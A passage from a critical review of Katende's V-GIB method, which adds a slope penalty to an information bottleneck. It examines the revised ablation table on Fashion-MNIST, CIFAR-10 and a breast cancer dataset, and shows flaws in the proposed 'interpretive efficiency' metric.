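- The comparison of 81 with 42 percent is with a random linear baseline. Almost any trained network would beat that, with or without a penalty.
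- The ablation, which should show what each part of the method contributes, changes several settings at once from row to row.
- On CIFAR-10, Katende trained with different fractions of the data, but the table has no network without the penalty. Accuracy that holds up as the data shrink might have held up anyway.

The efficiency ratio of 1.32 corresponds to a 24 percent saving in labels, not 32 percent, assuming that the value of a label stays the same as the number of labels changes. A method that gets 1.32 times as much out of each label as another needs 1/1.32, or 76 percent, as many labels.

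### The revised experiments

The new experiments are much better designed. Katende trained five versions of each network on 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the labels, three times each. One version had no added penalty. Another used an ordinary variational information bottleneck, which adds noise to the representation and penalizes unnecessary detail about the input. The full V-GIB added the slope and dimension penalties to this bottleneck, and the remaining two versions each left out one of those two penalties. The table shows accuracy in percent.

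| Dataset and share of labels | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | V-GIB without the slope penalty | Full V-GIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 1% | 67.3 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5% | 74.1 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 82.6 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 84.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 81.9 | 83.4 | 84.9 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 13.2 | 19.5 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 45.6 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 46.3 |
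| CIFAR-10, 10% | 51.2 | 46.8 | 50.4 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 52.7 | 55.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |

The largest gain, 21 points on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the labels, has little to do with smoothness, because the version without the slope penalty did just as well. The network trained the ordinary way barely beat random guessing (10 percent), and its representation hardly changed with the input. Its curvature, as Katende calls an estimate of the encoder's average squared slope, was 0.15, compared with 40 for the full V-GIB. The smoothest network in the comparison performed worst because it had learned almost nothing. Two of the bottleneck's three runs seem to have failed in the same way, since the average and spread of its results fit two runs at about 13 percent and one at about 31.

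The effect of the slope penalty is the difference between the last two columns. Averaged over the two datasets, it is 0.4 points with 1 or 5 percent of the labels and 2.5 points with 10 or 20 percent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if smoothness mainly helped when labels were scarce. Katende suggests that the penalty needs enough labelled data to shape the representation without overwhelming what the network learns from the labels.

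Adding only the slope penalty to the bottleneck raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 0.6 to 3.4 points. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with 5 percent of the labels, but raised it by 5.7 points with 10 percent and 3.5 points with 20 percent. Most of these differences could be due to chance, because each setting was run only three times. The 2.7-point gain on Fashion-MNIST with 10 percent of the labels is among the clearest, since the runs of each version varied by about one point.

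The penalty smoothed the image networks. With 20 percent of the labels, it reduced the average squared slope from 189 to 30 on Fashion-MNIST and from 339 to 38 on CIFAR-10. But it also changed how long the networks trained. Katende stopped each run when its score on validation images stopped improving. With 10 percent of the Fashion-MNIST labels, the best network came after 17 passes through the data with the penalty and 9 without it. With 1 percent, where the gain was smaller, both versions took about 19 passes. The penalty may help by delaying overfitting, in which case a lower learning rate or stronger weight decay might do the same. Ordinary training did slightly worse with 20 percent of the Fashion-MNIST labels than with 10, and its best network at 20 percent came after only five passes, so the baseline could probably be improved.

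One percent of CIFAR-10 is up to 50 labelled images per class, ten times as many as in a standard five-shot test. The encoder also trains on these same classes. The experiments therefore test learning from a small dataset, not whether a smooth encoder learns new classes quickly. The label counts also exclude the validation labels used to decide when to stop training.

Only one test used as few labels as a few-shot task. It used 1 percent of the labels in a breast cancer dataset, which was four examples. Accuracy was 83.3 percent with ordinary training and 81.0 percent with the full V-GIB, and Katende rightly calls this case unstable. With 5 percent of the labels, V-GIB raised accuracy from 81.6 to 89.8 percent, but removing the slope penalty left accuracy about the same, at 90.1 percent. The penalised networks weren't smoother on average there either, with a squared slope of 8.4 against 0.4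 for ordinary training. The AUC was 0.98 for both, so the penalised networks weren't much better at ranking cases by risk and gained accuracy mostly by placing the boundary between the two diagnoses better.

In the revised paper, Katende presents V-GIB as a serious alternative to ordinary training when labels are scarce, but accepts that the full method isn't always the best. The image results are consistent with this. They suggest that a slope penalty, which doesn't involve second derivatives, can improve accuracy by a few points on small datasets. This is weaker than the original claim. *GeoIB* (2026) introduces a separate method that also adds a geometric penalty to an information bottleneck, in this case on how much the encoder expands volumes. The method achieved a better balance between accuracy and compression than standard bottlenecks, which is a different goal from reducing the number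 of labels needed.

### Does interpretive efficiency measure interpretability?

Only the first version includes evidence from people. Six experts rated the coherence of the results between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5. These ratings are high, but the experts didn't rate a network trained without the penalty, so we can't tell whether smoothing raised them. The earlier studies of saliency maps did include such a comparison. The revised version states that it involves no human participants, so its claims about interpretability depend on the efficiency score.

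In the revised experiments, Katende estimates the information term from how well the network predicts labels, subtracts the penalties, and divides by the number of labelled training examples. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether a person can understand the representation. On CIFAR-10, the division makes the full V-GIB's efficiency fall by a factor of nine between 1 percent and 20 percent of the labels, even though accuracy rose from 34 to 59 percent. The score before division roughly doubled, from 0.50 to 1.07, while the number of labels grew twentyfold. The first version instead divides CIFAR-10 accuracy by a score for alignment with concepts, so a network with the same accuracy counts as more efficient when its alignment is worse.

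Katende soon replaced the definition with a new one in *Interpretive Efficiency* (2025), which divides a representation's score on a task by a reference score, such as that of the raw input. The measure must satisfy several axioms. One is that further processing can't raise a representation's efficiency, so no representation can score higher than the raw input when that is the reference. Another is that reversible changes of coordinates leave the score unchanged. The measure therefore gives the same score whether a representation's axes are readable or scrambled, and smoothly bending or flattening the representation doesn't affect it.

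In a test on small images of digits, the 64 raw pixel values scored 1.00. Sixteen PCA dimensions scored 0.34, although a simple classifier could still identify 95.1 percent of the digits from them. Katende takes the low score as a sign that most of the information in the pixels is redundant.

However, 0.34 can't be the share of label information that PCA kept. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 2.3 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By Fano's inequality, a classifier that is right 95.1 percent of the time needs at least 2.0 nats, so the true share is at least 0.87. The estimate is probably so low because Katende measured the information in each feature separately, which counts the same information many times when neighbouring pixels repeat it. In another test, on waves of two frequencies, one representation scored 1.14, although the maximum should be 1.

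The same paper restates the V-GIB objective as I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X), where Z is the representation. This formula is the ordinary information bottleneck and has no curvature penalty.
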